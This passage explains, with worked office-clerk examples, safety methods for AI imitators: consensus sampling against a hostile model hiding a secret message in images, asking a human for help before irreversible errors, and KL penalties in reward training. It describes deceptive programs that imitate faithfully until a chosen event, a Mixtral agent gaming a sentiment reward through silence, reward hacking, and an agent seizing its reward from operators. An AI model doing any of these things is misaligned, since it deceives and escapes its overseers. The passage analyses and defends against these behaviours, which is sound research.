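4. If it rejects $y$, start another round. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

An output is unlikely to be accepted if only one model assigns it high probability. The algorithm never inspects the output itself, which matters because some dangers are provably undetectable by inspection, such as a secret message that a model hides in an ordinary-looking image.

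To see why the method is safe, write $g(y)$ for the average of the $s$ smallest probabilities. The chance of drawing $y$ in a given round is the average of all $k$ probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of acceptance cancels that average, so each round outputs $y$ with probability exactly $g(y)$. Let $U$ be any set of unsafe outputs and $S$ the $s$ safest models. The $s$ smallest probabilities can't add up to more than the probabilities from the models in $S$, and there are at most $R$ rounds, so

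$$P(\text{unsafe output})\le R\sum_{y\in U}g(y)\le R\cdot\frac1s\sum_{i\in S}p_i(U).$$

The risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models. This bound holds for every set of outputs, so nobody has to define $U$ in advance.

Each round produces some output with probability $Z=\sum_y g(y)$, so the algorithm abstains with probability

$$(1-Z)^R.$$

Take $k=3$, $s=2$ and $R=10$. Two models have a risk of one in a million, and the third always gives an unsafe output. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe output about a third of the time. With consensus sampling, the risk is at most one in 100,000 per request. Over a million requests, that allows up to ten unsafe outputs on average, compared with one from a safe model alone.

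The abstention rate depends on the overlap between the two safe models, which is found by taking the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and adding these up. In this example, $Z$ is almost exactly half the overlap:

| Overlap of the safe models | $Z$ | Chance of abstaining after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| 20% | 0.1 | 35% |
| 1% | 0.005 | 95% |

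The same calculation limits how much information a hostile model can communicate. Kalai and colleagues show that the algorithm behaves as if the safe models produced $R$ outputs and the hostile ones could influence only which of these it releases, or whether it abstains. With ten rounds ($R = 10$), there are 11 possibilities, or about 3.5 bits per response, and these leaks add up over many responses.

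Consensus sampling doesn't need realizability in the Bayesian sense, since no model has to match the clerk exactly. But it also doesn't learn, so it treats a bad model the same way on the next request, whereas the Bayesian imitator eliminates a deceptive candidate after one query.

### Two small experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 random bits. One safe source was uniform, and the other produced 1s with probability 0.52. The third source hid a message of 1 to 16 bits. As the theory predicts, the method suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because a safe source often produces a short message by chance. Allowing more rounds reduced abstention.

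The other experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images. For 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images and a third hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in its images. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 altered images. Consensus sampling released none of them. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

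These conditions were favourable. Both ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. In that case the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, and the results are consistent with those rates, given how few prompts were tested. The hostile source also gave its own image a probability of one, which made it easy to reject. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could still be as high as 12%. Kalai and colleagues present the test as a check that the mechanism works, not as a measure of how well it resists good attacks.

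### Models that agree too little or too much

Low overlap between models is the main practical problem. Two language models may both write excellent reports and still almost never give similar probabilities to the same report, because small differences in wording accumulate. If the overlap in the example were one in a million, the algorithm would need about 1.4 million rounds for an even chance of producing an answer, and the bound on risk would exceed 100%.

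The office largely avoids this difficulty because it has only two possible decisions. If both safe models refuse an invoice with near certainty, they overlap almost completely, and a third model that always approves can cause abstention only 0.1% of the time. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest letting the large models pass short hints to a small trusted model, which writes the answer, but they haven't tested this.

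Models can also fail together. If all three approve the same fraudulent invoice, consensus sampling approves it too. An attacker who plants a secret trigger has to plant the same one in more than $k-s$ models, which means at least two of the three here. But some prompts defeat safety training in many language models, whoever trained them. Hubinger's concern about correlated networks applies here too. Using models from different developers makes them more likely to fail independently, but they are also likely to overlap less.

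### A version that never abstains

In December 2025, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposed a variant that always gives an answer. It runs the same $R$ rounds but stores the outputs it rejects. If every round fails, it takes up to $s$ rejected outputs with the highest chances of acceptance. For each, it adds up the $k-s$ largest probabilities that the models assigned to that output, then returns the output with the highest total.

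The bound on risk becomes

$$R\,\mu+(1-Z)^R\rho,$$

where $\mu$ is the average risk of the safe models and $\rho$ is the chance that this last step returns something unsafe. The proof treats the second term as negligible, which is reasonable only if $(1-Z)^R$ is tiny. With an overlap of 20% and ten rounds, it is 35%.

The last step can also favour the hostile model. Suppose the two safe models share 20% of their outputs, and neither ever produces the other's remaining 80%. The third, hostile model always gives the same unsafe output, to which each safe model assigns a probability of one in a million. Outputs that only one safe model would produce have no chance of acceptance, so the unsafe output usually ranks among the top two rejected ones. The last step then selects it, because the hostile model gave it a probability of one. The variant returns the unsafe output about a third of the time,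 roughly as often as picking a model at random would.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* reports that the variant was safer and more useful than the original in experiments, at similar speed. It also criticizes the original because colluding models can make safe outputs less likely to be accepted. Collusion can cause more abstention, but the original bound on risk holds whatever the hostile models do. For an imitator with a clerk available, always giving an answer is a poor reason to accept the extra risk, since the clerk can decide whenever the models don't agree. A more promising addition is a feedback step. When someone later judges an output unsafe, the system stops using the model that gave that output the highest probability for similar tasks.

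## Asking for help when a single error cannot be undone

Over a million requests, Hedge may make about 2,628 more errors than the best candidate. This meets the usual standard for success, because the excess errors per request fall towards zero as the deployment gets longer. But if each of those errors has a 1% chance of bankrupting the company, the chance of surviving all of them is about one in 300 billion, and a longer deployment allows more errors.

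*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Its stricter goal is for the imitator's total risk of causing a catastrophe to approach the demonstrator's.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe on request $t$ if the office takes action $a$ in situation $x$, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of getting through all $T$ requests is the product of these numbers. If $c(x)$ is the clerk's action and $a_t$ is the action taken with the imitator running, the regret is

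$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,c(x_t))-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

For example, if the clerk would get through with probability 99.9% and the imitator with 99.4%, the regret is 0.005.

The goal is subconstant regret, meaning that the expected value of $R_T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. The share of requests that the imitator hands to the clerk should go to zero too. Regret can shrink as $T$ grows because an imitator that expects a longer deployment can choose more cautious settings from the start, and these can more than make up for the risk from the extra requests. A given deployment doesn't become safer as it runs, since the risks of successive requests accumulate.

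The imitator never observes $\mu_t$. An office finds out whether a payment ruined it, but not how likely ruin was. The imitator therefore learns only from queries, and its guarantee must hold for every pattern of risks the assumptions allow.

### Learning from similar requests

The main assumption is local generalization. If the clerk chose an action in one situation, that action must be nearly as safe as the clerk's own choice in a similar situation. Formally, each situation is a point in $n$-dimensional space, and some constant $L$ satisfies

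$$|\mu_t(x,c(x))-\mu_t(x,c(x'))|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all situations $x$ and $x'$. With $L=0.01$, copying the clerk's action from a request at distance 0.001 changes the risk of catastrophe by at most one in 100,000.

The clerk can still approve a request for $4,999.99 and refuse one for $5,000 without violating the assumption, as long as approving the $5,000 would do almost no harm. But suppose a fraudster copies a genuine invoice and changes one digit of the bank account number. The assumption fails if the distance measure puts the two invoices close together.

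### Why a few queries aren't enough in general

Local generalization alone doesn't make the goal achievable. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case expected regret goes to 1. In other words, there are offices where the clerk would certainly avoid catastrophe and the imitator almost certainly causes one. The requests in the proof are independent draws from the interval between 0 and 1, and it doesn't help the imitator to know all of them in advance. The construction is as follows:

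1. Cut the interval into $f$ equal sections. For each section, flip a coin to decide whether approving or refusing is the safe action.
2. Give the safe action no risk. Let the risk of the other action rise from zero at the edges of the section to $L/(2f)$ in the middle.
3. Both actions are safe at the edges, so neighbouring sections can have different safe actions without violating local generalization. A query in one section therefore reveals nothing about the others.
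4. After $g$ queries, at least $f-g$ sections remain unexplored. The imitator can only guess there, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

Suppose $L=1$ and the imitator makes 10,000 queries in a million requests. With 20,000 sections, at least half are unexplored, so the imitator errs on about 250,000 requests. Each wrong action has, on average, a one in 80,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the office has about a 4% chance of avoiding one.

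The adversary must use far more sections than there are queries, so that most sections stay unexplored, but far fewer than there are requests, because errors in very narrow sections are almost harmless. With a million sections, even an imitator that was always wrong would get through with a probability of at least 61%. If queries are a vanishing share of requests, the adversary can always choose a suitable number, such as $\sqrt{gT}$.

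In this construction, the clerk's rule can switch between approving and refusing any number of times, so the model class has infinite VC dimension. The positive results exclude this case by assuming that the clerk follows one rule from a known class, and that either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the requests are smoothed.

### Few errors, and only small ones

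The algorithm combines an ordinary online learner with a check for unfamiliar requests:

1. Let the learner propose an action. In the original version, the learner is a form of Hedge that updates its weights only after queries.
2. Look through the stored requests for the nearest one on which the clerk took that same action.
3. If it is farther away than a threshold $r$, query the clerk and store the new request with the clerk's decision.
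4. Otherwise, follow the proposal.
5. In addition, query a random share of all requests, so that the learner keeps receiving feedback.

Suppose the learner proposes approving an invoice for $6,000. The nearest stored invoice is for $6,010, but the clerk refused it, and the nearest approved one is for $4,000. The refusal is no evidence that approval is safe, so the algorithm measures the distance to the $4,000 invoice and probably asks the clerk for help.

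If the imitator acts alone and errs, there is a stored request within distance $r$ on which the clerk took the same action. By local generalization, the error adds at most $Lr$ to the risk. The gap between two products of probabilities is at most the sum of the gaps between their factors, so if the learner makes $M$ wrong proposals,

$$R_T\le L\,r\,M .$$

Both parts are needed. Without the distance check, a learner could make all its errors on the largest payments. An imitator that only copied the nearest stored decision could make a million small errors, and keeping their total cost low would require a tiny $r$ and very many queries.

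The distance check also causes only a limited number of queries. At most $M$ of them follow a wrong proposal. When the proposal was right, any two queried requests with the same decision must be more than $r$ apart, so only a limited number of them fit into the space. That number grows roughly as $(D/r)^n$, where $D$ is the largest distance between any two requests.

Without local generalization, an imitator can fail even on a very simple class. Plaut and colleagues consider a clerk who approves only requests inside one hidden band, when any single error means certain catastrophe. If the range is divided into 100,000 possible bands, an imitator with 10,000 queries has at most a 10% chance of finding the right one. Out of a million requests, about ten will probably fall inside that band. An imitator that hasn't found the band errs if it refuses all of them, and if it guesses where the band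 is, it is almost certainly wrong. Catastrophe is therefore about 90% likely, although the class has VC dimension 2 and the requests are independent draws.

### A million cut-offs

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the follow-up by Plaut and colleagues that supplied the office's protocol, proves that the method doesn't require Hedge. It can start with any learner that performs well when it sees every answer, and query each request with probability $k/T$. If the learner's regret over $k$ requests is at most $R(k)$ with every answer visible, its regret over $T$ requests with these random queries is at most $(T/k)R(k)$. Adding the distance check then gives the bound above.

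For the million cut-offs, the learner can be the halving algorithm, which makes at most 19 errors. We scale the amounts to run from 0 to 1 and set $r=0.001$, which corresponds to $10. If the imitator queries about 31,600 requests at random, it makes at most about 601 wrong proposals on average. With $L=0.01$, the total added risk of catastrophe is at most 0.6%. The distance check adds at most about 1,600 queries, so the clerk handles about 33,000 requests out of a million.

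Cut-offs that can be any real number are harder to learn, because an adversary can force a learner that never asks for help to make an error on every request. Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for this case. It divides the range into 10,000 intervals, asks the clerk about the first request in each, and copies that answer for later requests in the same interval. Once an interval has received 100 requests, the algorithm splits it in half and asks the clerk about the next request in any half that has no answer yet.

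An adversary can keep aiming at the cut-off, but every 100 requests halve the interval, and with it the harm each error can do. The imitator may still make many errors, but with $L=0.01$ the total added risk is at most 0.04%, using at most 50,000 queries.

### The cost of more features

These results use only the amount of each invoice. For situations with $n$ features, Plaut and colleagues choose $r=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and obtain

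$$\text{regret}\sim T^{-1/(2n+2)},\qquad \text{queries}\sim T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)} .$$

The first expression is also the share of requests that go to the clerk, before constants and other factors. For a million requests, the formulas give:

| Features $n$ | Distance threshold $r$ | Regret factor | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 316,000 |
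| 10 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 534,000 |
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 873,000 |

The original algorithm's rates were $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ for regret and $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for queries. With ten features and $T = 10^6$, these give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 queries, so the follow-up makes many fewer queries but has slightly higher regret.

With ten features, the clerk still decides more than half of the requests. Reducing that share to 10% would take $10^{22}$ requests. The full regret bound also includes $L$ and, for smoothed requests, a factor of about $d\ln T$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. If $d=10$, the regret bound for a million requests is about $74L$, ignoring constants. This bound limits the risk only if $L$ is below about 0.014.

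A real invoice has a supplier, a history, bank details and free text, which could easily amount to hundreds of features. For inputs this rich, the theorem guarantees that the imitator will eventually need less help, but not that the reduction will be useful within a million requests. This is partly because the imitator starts with no data and has to explore the whole input space through queries. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a record of earlier decisions could improve the bounds significantly.

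The imitator must also measure distances perfectly. It must recognize when a request is unlike all the relevant stored ones, though it doesn't need to know $L$ or how the situations are encoded. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is still an open problem, and a fraudster would look for invoices that the detector wrongly classifies as familiar.

### Heaven or Hell

So far, the regret covers only the risk of catastrophe when the clerk and the imitator handle the same requests, but the people running an office also want its work done well.

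Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one that leads to high reward forever and one that leads to low reward forever. If it can learn only by trying them, it has to guess, and it can never recover from a wrong guess.

This problem would disappear if the agent could be reset, or if we assumed it could always return to a good situation. When a demonstrator is available, the agent can instead ask which action to take.

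To extend their guarantee to reward, Plaut and colleagues run the clerk and the imitator separately from the same starting point, so each meets the situations that its own decisions produce. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next situation, which may change by at most $Lr$ when the imitator copies the clerk's action from a situation at distance $r$.

The algorithm stays the same, and the proof treats these changes in probability as the harm to be limited. If the total harm is at most $R$, the chance of being in any given set of situations can never be more than $R$ lower for the imitator than for the clerk. When each request earns a reward between 0 and 1, worse situations therefore cost at most $TR$ over the whole deployment. Wrong actions cost at most another $M$, so

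$$\text{lost reward}\le M+TR .$$

For the million cut-offs, this is about $601+6{,}010$, or 0.7% of the largest possible reward. The regret $R$ must be subconstant, because if it stayed constant as $T$ grew, the lost reward could grow in proportion to $T$.

This was the first guarantee of its kind for environments with infinitely many situations and no resets. In $n$ dimensions, the lost reward grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, so with ten features the formula again gives about 534,000 out of a million. The guarantee also requires the clerk to always make the same decision in the same situation, whereas Cohen and colleagues allow a clerk who acts partly at random.

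### Improving on a cautious demonstrator

The imitator in these theorems does not observe rewards and is only guaranteed to do almost as well as the clerk. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, had already designed an agent that also uses rewards and can do better than its demonstrator. It works in environments with "traps", situations that permanently reduce the reward the agent can earn.

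The agent considers $N$ hypotheses. Each describes both how the environment works and how the demonstrator behaves, and the numbers of situations and actions are finite. The demonstrator must satisfy two conditions in every situation: it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and it takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$. The agent then works as follows:

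1. At the start of each interval of fixed length, draw a hypothesis at random according to its posterior weight, and plan to follow the best policy under that hypothesis.
2. Before each action, check whether any surviving hypothesis implies that the demonstrator would never take it. If so, query the demonstrator.
3. Otherwise, take the action.
4. Update the weights after every step, and discard any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold $\eta$.

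The demonstrator's behaviour thus shows which actions are safe, and the rewards show which of those are best. Suppose a clerk chooses at random among three safe ways to pay suppliers and picks the cheapest 10% of the time. An accurate imitator would also pick it 10% of the time, whereas Kosoy's agent can learn to pick it every time.

To limit the number of queries, the proof measures information. The agent starts with uncertainty of $\ln N$, and each query removes an amount of order $\eta\varepsilon$ or more on average. The expected number of queries is therefore of order

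$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\varepsilon}.$$

The chance of discarding the true hypothesis is at most about $\eta N$. With ten hypotheses, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\eta=0.001$, that chance is at most about 1%, and the agent needs about 23,000 queries, ignoring constants. With a million hypotheses, keeping the bound at 1% requires $\eta=10^{-8}$ and about 14 billion queries.

Kosoy's agent discounts later rewards, so its effective horizon $H$ replaces $T$. With the best settings, total regret grows as $H^{3/4}$ and queries as $H^{1/4}$, much more slowly than in high-dimensional spaces. But the regret bound includes a factor of $N^{3/2}$. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible loss at a horizon of a million steps, even with ten hypotheses, two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$.

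Kosoy's approach requires a short list of hypotheses that includes the truth, along with a demonstrator who never falls into a trap. Plaut and colleagues' approach allows infinitely many rules and a demonstrator who takes risks, but it requires a trustworthy measure of similarity and does not guarantee better performance than the demonstrator's.

### When nobody can answer

A clerk may be away or have too many systems to supervise. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent that has no demonstrator. It can always either do nothing, which earns zero, or follow an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between situations.

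Ordinary exploration fails when an error cannot be undone. If requests are sometimes so unfamiliar that their average distance from the familiar situation is infinite, an agent that always acts on its first request can have infinite expected regret. If every request is very far from the familiar situation, even a cautious agent can't find out safely whether acting would be worthwhile, and no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret.

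Liaw and Plaut's agent does nothing outside a region of radius $\ln T$ around the familiar situation. It divides the region into small cells and acts in each one until the results show that acting there is harmful. It therefore learns from its own errors, but only where they can't be too large. For independent draws from a fixed distribution, its regret grows as

$$T^{(n+1)/(n+2)}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,P(\|x\|\ge\ln T),$$

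ignoring constants. Even with one feature and a million requests, the first term is about 1.9 million. An agent that always did nothing would lose at most one million compared with the best possible decisions, so the bound isn't yet informative at this scale.

The agent also depends on inaction being harmless. An office can hold a doubtful payment for a day, but if it holds every unfamiliar payment indefinitely, suppliers will stop delivering.

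## Training an imitator further for reward

An imitator that matches the clerk also repeats the clerk's mistakes. Developers want language models to do better than the people who wrote their training text, so they train the models in two stages. A model first learns to predict human text, which makes it an imitator. Reinforcement learning then adjusts it to earn more reward, such as a higher score from a second model that predicts which answers people prefer.

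The reward never captures quite what the developers want, and enough training will find answers that score well for bad reasons. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual countermeasure, a KL penalty for leaving the imitator. The new policy $\pi$ maximizes

$$\mathbb E\bigl[r(x,y)\bigr]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model, often the imitator itself, and $\beta$ is the price of departing from it. The best policy has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives:

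$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the imitator would approve a certain payment one time in a million, and approving it earns a reward of 1 while refusing earns nothing. The new policy approves it about 2.2% of the time with $\beta=0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta=0.05$. The approval probability would be certain not to increase only if it started at exactly zero, since multiplying zero leaves it at zero.

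### Current practice

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, write that developers hold all cutting-edge language models near a purely predictive model in this way. That is out of date. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) still calls the penalty widely adopted, but recent reports on large open-weight models show several departures from it:

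- *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a penalty whose best strength depends on the subject. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none at all can work better.
- *GLM-5* (2026) describes reasoning training without the penalty, which the developers removed "to accelerate RL improvement". They had also used reinforcement learning to improve the example answers for the earlier supervised stage, so even the starting model didn't simply imitate people.
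- The developers of *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) train more than ten specialist models for reward, then train one final model to match them. The last step minimizes a KL divergence, but from the specialists rather than from an imitator.

These reports don't show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still use the penalty.

Some developers drop the penalty because of hardware limits. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a smaller model, was trained without it because a reference model wouldn't fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used. Other developers may be training without a penalty and not know it. According to *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), one way of coding the penalty is equivalent to leaving it out, apart from some added noise.

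A KL term in the code may have another purpose, such as stabilizing training. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), training collapsed without one when the reward came only at the end of a task. That term measured the distance from a recent version of the policy, so the policy could still drift, in small steps, any distance from where it began.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

Where developers do keep the penalty, its protection depends on how the imitator differs from the human. Three divergences matter:

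1. Learning guarantees for an ordinary Bayesian imitator bound the divergence from the clerk to the imitator, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{clerk}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$.
2. The penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$.
3. Safety needs a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\text{new policy}\,\|\,\text{clerk})$.

The third divergence can be large even when the first two are small, which can't happen with ordinary distances. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a single yes-or-no choice. In the earlier example of the clerk who never approves payments to a certain country, suppose the imitator approves 0.5% of them. The first divergence is then about 0.005. If the new policy is identical to the imitator, the second is zero, but the third is infinite.

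Reward training can make that 0.5% much more harmful. Suppose the imitator gives 99.5% of its posterior weight to a candidate that never approves these payments and 0.5% to one that always does, and the new policy approves 100 of them in a row. The first approval adds $\ln 200$, or about 5.3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), to the policy's divergence from the imitator. An ordinary predictor treats every action in its history as the clerk's, so one approval rules out the candidate that never approves. The predictor then assigns approval probability 1, and the other 99 approvals add nothing. If the imitator learned only from the clerk's own decisions, each of the 100 approvals would add 5.3 nats, for a total of 530.

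### A switch that the data can't rule out

The main theorem generalizes this example to an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, an idealized form of Bayesian prediction in which the candidate models are all computer programs. Each extra bit of program length halves a program's prior weight. $K(z)$ denotes the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $z$.

Suppose an event $E$ happens for the first time. Let $U$ be the function that scores the agent's whole history, $q$ the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and $v$ any expected score below the best achievable. Then some policy scores above $v$ on average, and whatever it observes, its KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the deployment is at most

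$$\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(vq)+d .$$

The constant $d$ covers a small amount of fixed code, and doesn't depend on the event or on how long the deployment lasts. The proof constructs a modified copy of every candidate:

1. Take any program that predicts the clerk. Add an instruction to search for a policy that scores above $v$, and to follow it once $E$ has happened. The search needs the number $vq$ to know when to stop.
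2. The addition takes at most $\Delta$ bits, so the modified program has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's prior weight.
3. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens. No record of the clerk's decisions before then can change the ratio of their weights.
4. When $E$ happens, the modified programs together therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the posterior weight.
5. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the high-scoring policy gives it. The logarithm of that factor is the bound.

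If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the switch requires at most 69 nats. Even an average limit of 0.001 nats per request allows a total of 1,000 nats over a million requests, which is enough for a $\Delta$ of 1,443 bits, or about 180 characters of code.

The modified programs resemble deceptive models, since they imitate faithfully until a chosen moment. However, none of them needs much weight in the imitator, because the reward training increases the small probability they contribute.

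More human data helps only by using up simple events, so that the next new one takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. It grows so slowly because large round numbers are easy to describe. "The first request after number one trillion" is a short description of something that has never happened, and larger round numbers are always available. A policy can imitate the clerk until such a moment without using any of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

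### What the theorem depends on

Steps 1 and 2 rely on the program-length prior. The class must contain the modified programs, and a short addition to a program must reduce its weight only modestly. The office's million cut-offs include no rule that changes after request number 500,000, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. It doesn't directly apply to neural networks either. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs, but accept that this doesn't guarantee the theory carries over.

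The bound also depends on the imitator treating the new policy's actions as if the clerk had taken them, as in the example with 100 payments. Language models do something similar, because their own earlier words are part of the text they continue.

Finally, the theorem shows only that a high-scoring policy is within budget. Whether that is dangerous depends on the reward and on whether training can find the policy. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward from its operators.

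Replacing KL divergence with another measure may make matters worse. Total variation distance, for example, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is limited to 1%, a policy could take a disastrous but highly rewarded course 1% of the time, even if the reference were a perfect copy of a clerk who would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximize the reward. A limit on KL divergence at least prevents the policy from taking actions that the reference would never take.

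### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from 2023. The base version only predicts text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and the unmodified base model wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave a reward from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). An episode ended at 256 tokens (word fragments).

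An ordinary per-token penalty didn't work. Either the agent found a strategy so rewarding that the penalty hardly mattered, or the penalty was so high that the agent learned nothing. The researchers instead built a network with a fixed KL budget for the whole episode, either 10 or 20 nats. They trained seven agents and discarded one with a budget of 10 nats because it earned much less reward than the others.

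The agents learned to say nothing. An empty line from the teacher tends to produce an empty reply from the student, which the classifier scores as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short turns also leave room for more replies, and so for more rewards. The agent with a budget of 20 nats used much of it early to establish mutual silence, which then took little more to maintain. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more turns. The agent with 10 nats had too little budget for that switch and kept the conversation silent only part of the time.

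GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of pairs, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same budget halves the average divergence per token. Yet the share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

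A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does in one of every 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,026 conversations in Mixtral's training data contains a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was farther from the people who wrote the training data than from the base model. But they didn't measure the share, and broken or empty transcripts in the data could make it higher than they suppose.

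The experiment supports the claim that reward training can amplify a simple behaviour that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't test whether the best policies for a reward are generally simple, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. Mixtral is also far weaker than current models, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a newer one in published work. The closest later work studies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the direction of parameter updates changed much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs. Restricting updates to directions from clean training delayed the exploitation of shortcuts in mathematics, but this provides little evidence about divergence from a human.

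### Staying close to an imitator that defers

The proposed remedy is to measure the penalty from the deferring imitator of Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which gives each action the lowest probability that any kept candidate gives it. Call this probability $\nu_\alpha(a)$, and the clerk's own $\mu(a)$. While the true candidate is in the set, $\nu_\alpha(a)\le\mu(a)$ for every action. A smaller reference probability can only raise the divergence, so

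$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

Any policy within a given budget of the deferring imitator is therefore within the same budget of the clerk. As before, the chance that this ever fails is at most $\alpha$ divided by the true candidate's prior weight. In the example with 100 payments, the true candidate gives approval zero probability, so even one approval would exceed any finite budget. The modified programs don't matter either, because the true candidate overrides them.

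That limit assumes the imitator learns only from queries. If it also counted the new policy's actions as evidence, a policy that kept acting differently from the clerk could cause the imitator to drop the true candidate.

Keeping the policy close to the clerk also gives little protection if the budget is large. Suppose the clerk has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing some disaster. A policy within 10 nats of the clerk could cause it with a probability of up to about 52%, and a policy within 0.1 nats with a probability of up to about 0.7%. Only actions that the clerk would never take are ruled out at every budget.

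Under a small budget, there may be no policy that can always act. In the earlier example, the lowest probabilities among the three candidates were 0.2 for approving and 0.1 for refusing. A policy that must decide such a request itself uses at least $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.2 nats, so a budget of 10 allows at most eight such decisions. If the candidates disagree completely, a single decision exceeds any finite budget. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the new policy decline to act and query the demonstrator instead. To discourage needless queries, developers could give zero reward to any run in which the policy declines.

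Nobody has tested the remedy, because computing the deferring imitator exactly is intractable and no leading language model approximates it. Cohen and colleagues suggest an ensemble of models might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant explanation of the demonstrator's behaviour. They also expect the method to perform somewhat worse, since a policy that must stay close to people can't use strategies that no person would try.

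## What the guarantees assume about the human

A policy that stays close to the deferring imitator stays close to the clerk only if one of the candidate programs matches the clerk exactly, and no practical class will contain an exact match for a person. The guarantees also assume that the clerk always follows the same rule, makes decisions worth copying and answers when asked.

### Two wrong models of one clerk

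Suppose the clerk approves 70% of ordinary invoices, with no pattern that anyone can find, and never approves payments to a certain country. The imitator has two candidates with equal prior weight, and both are wrong:

| | Approves ordinary invoices | Approves payments to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 70% | 0% |
| Candidate A | 70% | 90% |
| Candidate B | 60% | 0% |

On ordinary invoices the candidates nearly agree, so the deferring imitator queries only 10% of the time. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 1.02 on average. With α = $10^{-8}$, the imitator drops B after about 850 queries, or 8,500 ordinary invoices. It then has only one candidate, so no disagreement can arise and it never queries again. If the first payment to the forbidden country arrives after that, the imitator approves it with probability 90% and gets no feedback that this was an error.

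The $\alpha/w$ limit on losing the true candidate doesn't help, because the class never contained the true candidate. Cohen and colleagues don't cover approximate models of the clerk in their theorems, though they think it plausible that the imitator will seldom cause a bad event if the best approximation in the class seldom does. But the posterior ranks approximations by how well they predict the requests that happened to arrive. A is the best approximation here by that measure, and it routinely causes the bad event.

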